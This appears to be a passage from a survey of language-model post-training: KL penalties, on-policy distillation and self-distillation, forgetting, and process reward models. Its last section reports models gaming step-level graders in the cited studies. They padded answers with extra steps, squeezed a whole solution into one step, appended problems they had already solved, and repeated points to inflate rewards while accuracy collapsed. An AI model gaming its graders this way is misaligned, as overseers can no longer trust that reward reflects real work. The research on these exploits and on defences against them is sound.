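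All three of their models collapsed when they added the KL penalty to the reward before normalising. Shah and colleagues had stable runs with a KL penalty in the reward, so including it doesn't always cause collapse. The order of normalisation could explain the difference, but the models and training set-ups also differed.

The table gives pass@16 in per cent for two sizes of Qwen3.

| | 4B, AIME 2024 | 4B, AIME 2025 | 30B, AIME 2024 | 30B, AIME 2025 |
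|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 29.4 | 34.2 | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty on each token | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 22.0 |
| FRPO | 41.1 | 42.2 | 63.9 | 45.2 |

FRPO was clearly best on the 30B model, where it also kept entropy higher, but the ordinary penalty was better on the 4B model. The 4B model with the ordinary penalty beat every 30B model on AIME 2025, so the 30B baselines may have been poorly tuned. The reported uncertainties come from resampling the test answers, so they don't include variation between training runs.

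### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the teacher's log-probabilities as a dense reward. The reward is often the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.30. If the student gives it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is 1.39.

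Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Training on a teacher's own text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach comment on the beginner's own moves. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe this method or a close variant.

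With β = 1 and a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, the reference terms in the KL-penalised objective cancel, so the method's target is the teacher's own distribution. If the teacher's answers are all alike, a perfectly trained student's will be too. Many implementations treat the student's text as fixed when they compute the gradient, so they leave out each token's effect on later tokens, which FRPO restores.

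*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a better teacher produces a better student only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student hasn't already seen in training. Even a high-scoring teacher can lack such abilities if it comes from the same model family as the student.

In self-distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher copy receives extra information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher sees a demonstration of the task. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), described in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), the teacher sees feedback such as an error message. The student has to produce the same behaviour without this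 information.

### Does distillation protect earlier abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues report that SDFT causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and lets a model learn several skills in sequence without losing performance. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports that SDPO balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on programming problems.

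Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested SDPO on longer sequences of tasks, training on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised AIME accuracy from 33% to 56% after the mathematics stage, compared with 45% for GRPO, but accuracy fell back to 34% by the end of the sequence. Tool-use accuracy ended at 9.9%, whereas the untrained model had scored 49% and 76% on the two tool-use benchmarks. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the untrained model in every category.

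These results are compatible with the original claim about programming. When Wang and colleagues trained on programming alone, SDPO with a frozen teacher beat GRPO on eight of ten benchmarks, including most of those that tested other skills. However, GRPO hardly improved on the main programming benchmark (46.7% to 46.8%), so the comparison isn't between models that had improved equally at programming. The large losses appeared when models were trained on one task after another.

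How the teacher was updated also affected stability. In one version, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, and performance collapsed to near zero after the third task. When trained only on mathematics, this version averaged 65.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 71.8% when the teacher received a matching update once every ten steps and was frozen in between. Wang and colleagues suggest that constant updates feed the student's quirks back into the teacher, which then rewards them at every token.

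Scoring more tokens didn't always help. Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final response improved tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format. But it hurt performance in mathematics and science, where long reasoning contains redundant checks and mistakes that the student learns to copy.

A more controlled test separates the source of the text from the rest of the training method. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three reasoning tasks and used it to teach a 1-billion-parameter one. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate, with three random seeds for each setting.

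Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks was between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, so the higher rate brought almost no benefit.

This challenges the idea that training on a model's own text is enough to protect it from forgetting. It fits better with the finding in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, because both versions here imitate the same teacher. Training on the student's own text did improve results on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, though this advantage didn't reliably survive later reinforcement learning. The study compares forms of distillation with each other, not with GRPO,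 and its main students are very small.

### More scores to exploit

A step grader judges every step of an answer, while a grader of finished answers judges each answer only once. Suppose the step grader has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each bad step, independently of the others. An answer with 20 bad steps then has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved, and training makes the approved step more common.

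The rule for combining the step scores can create further loopholes. When the reward is their sum, every extra approved step raises it. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained with this reward learned to write more steps that discussed the problem and fewer that tried to solve it, since attempts at a solution could be wrong.

When the reward is the average of the step scores, a model can raise it by padding the solution with correct steps. A solution with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises the score to 0.9. Models learned to do this in the experiments of *ScalePRM* (2025). Under another rule that divided by the number of steps, they put the entire solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1. Some models also appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The grader gave these answers perfect scores, while accuracy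 on the test problems was close to zero.

Repetition is another common exploit. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), training with two kinds of step grader quickly raised the reward, but answers became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. A grader designed to connect each step to the final outcome avoided this. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques repeated identical points, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then made the scoring prompt check for repeated arguments first.

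A flawed grader can lower accuracy even when it is not used for training. On a data-analysis benchmark, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large mathematics grader, to choose the best of several answers. Doubling the number of candidates from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy from 31.3% to 29.1%, because the grader had more chances to choose a wrong answer. With DataPRM as the grader, the same change raised accuracy from 39.8% to 40.9%.

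*Stop Summation* defends against padding by scoring an answer using only its lowest-scoring step. An extra step can lower that minimum but never raise it, so padding can't help. The rule doesn't correct errors in the step scores, however. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that also checked final answers, both reward and accuracy fell sharply at training step 365.
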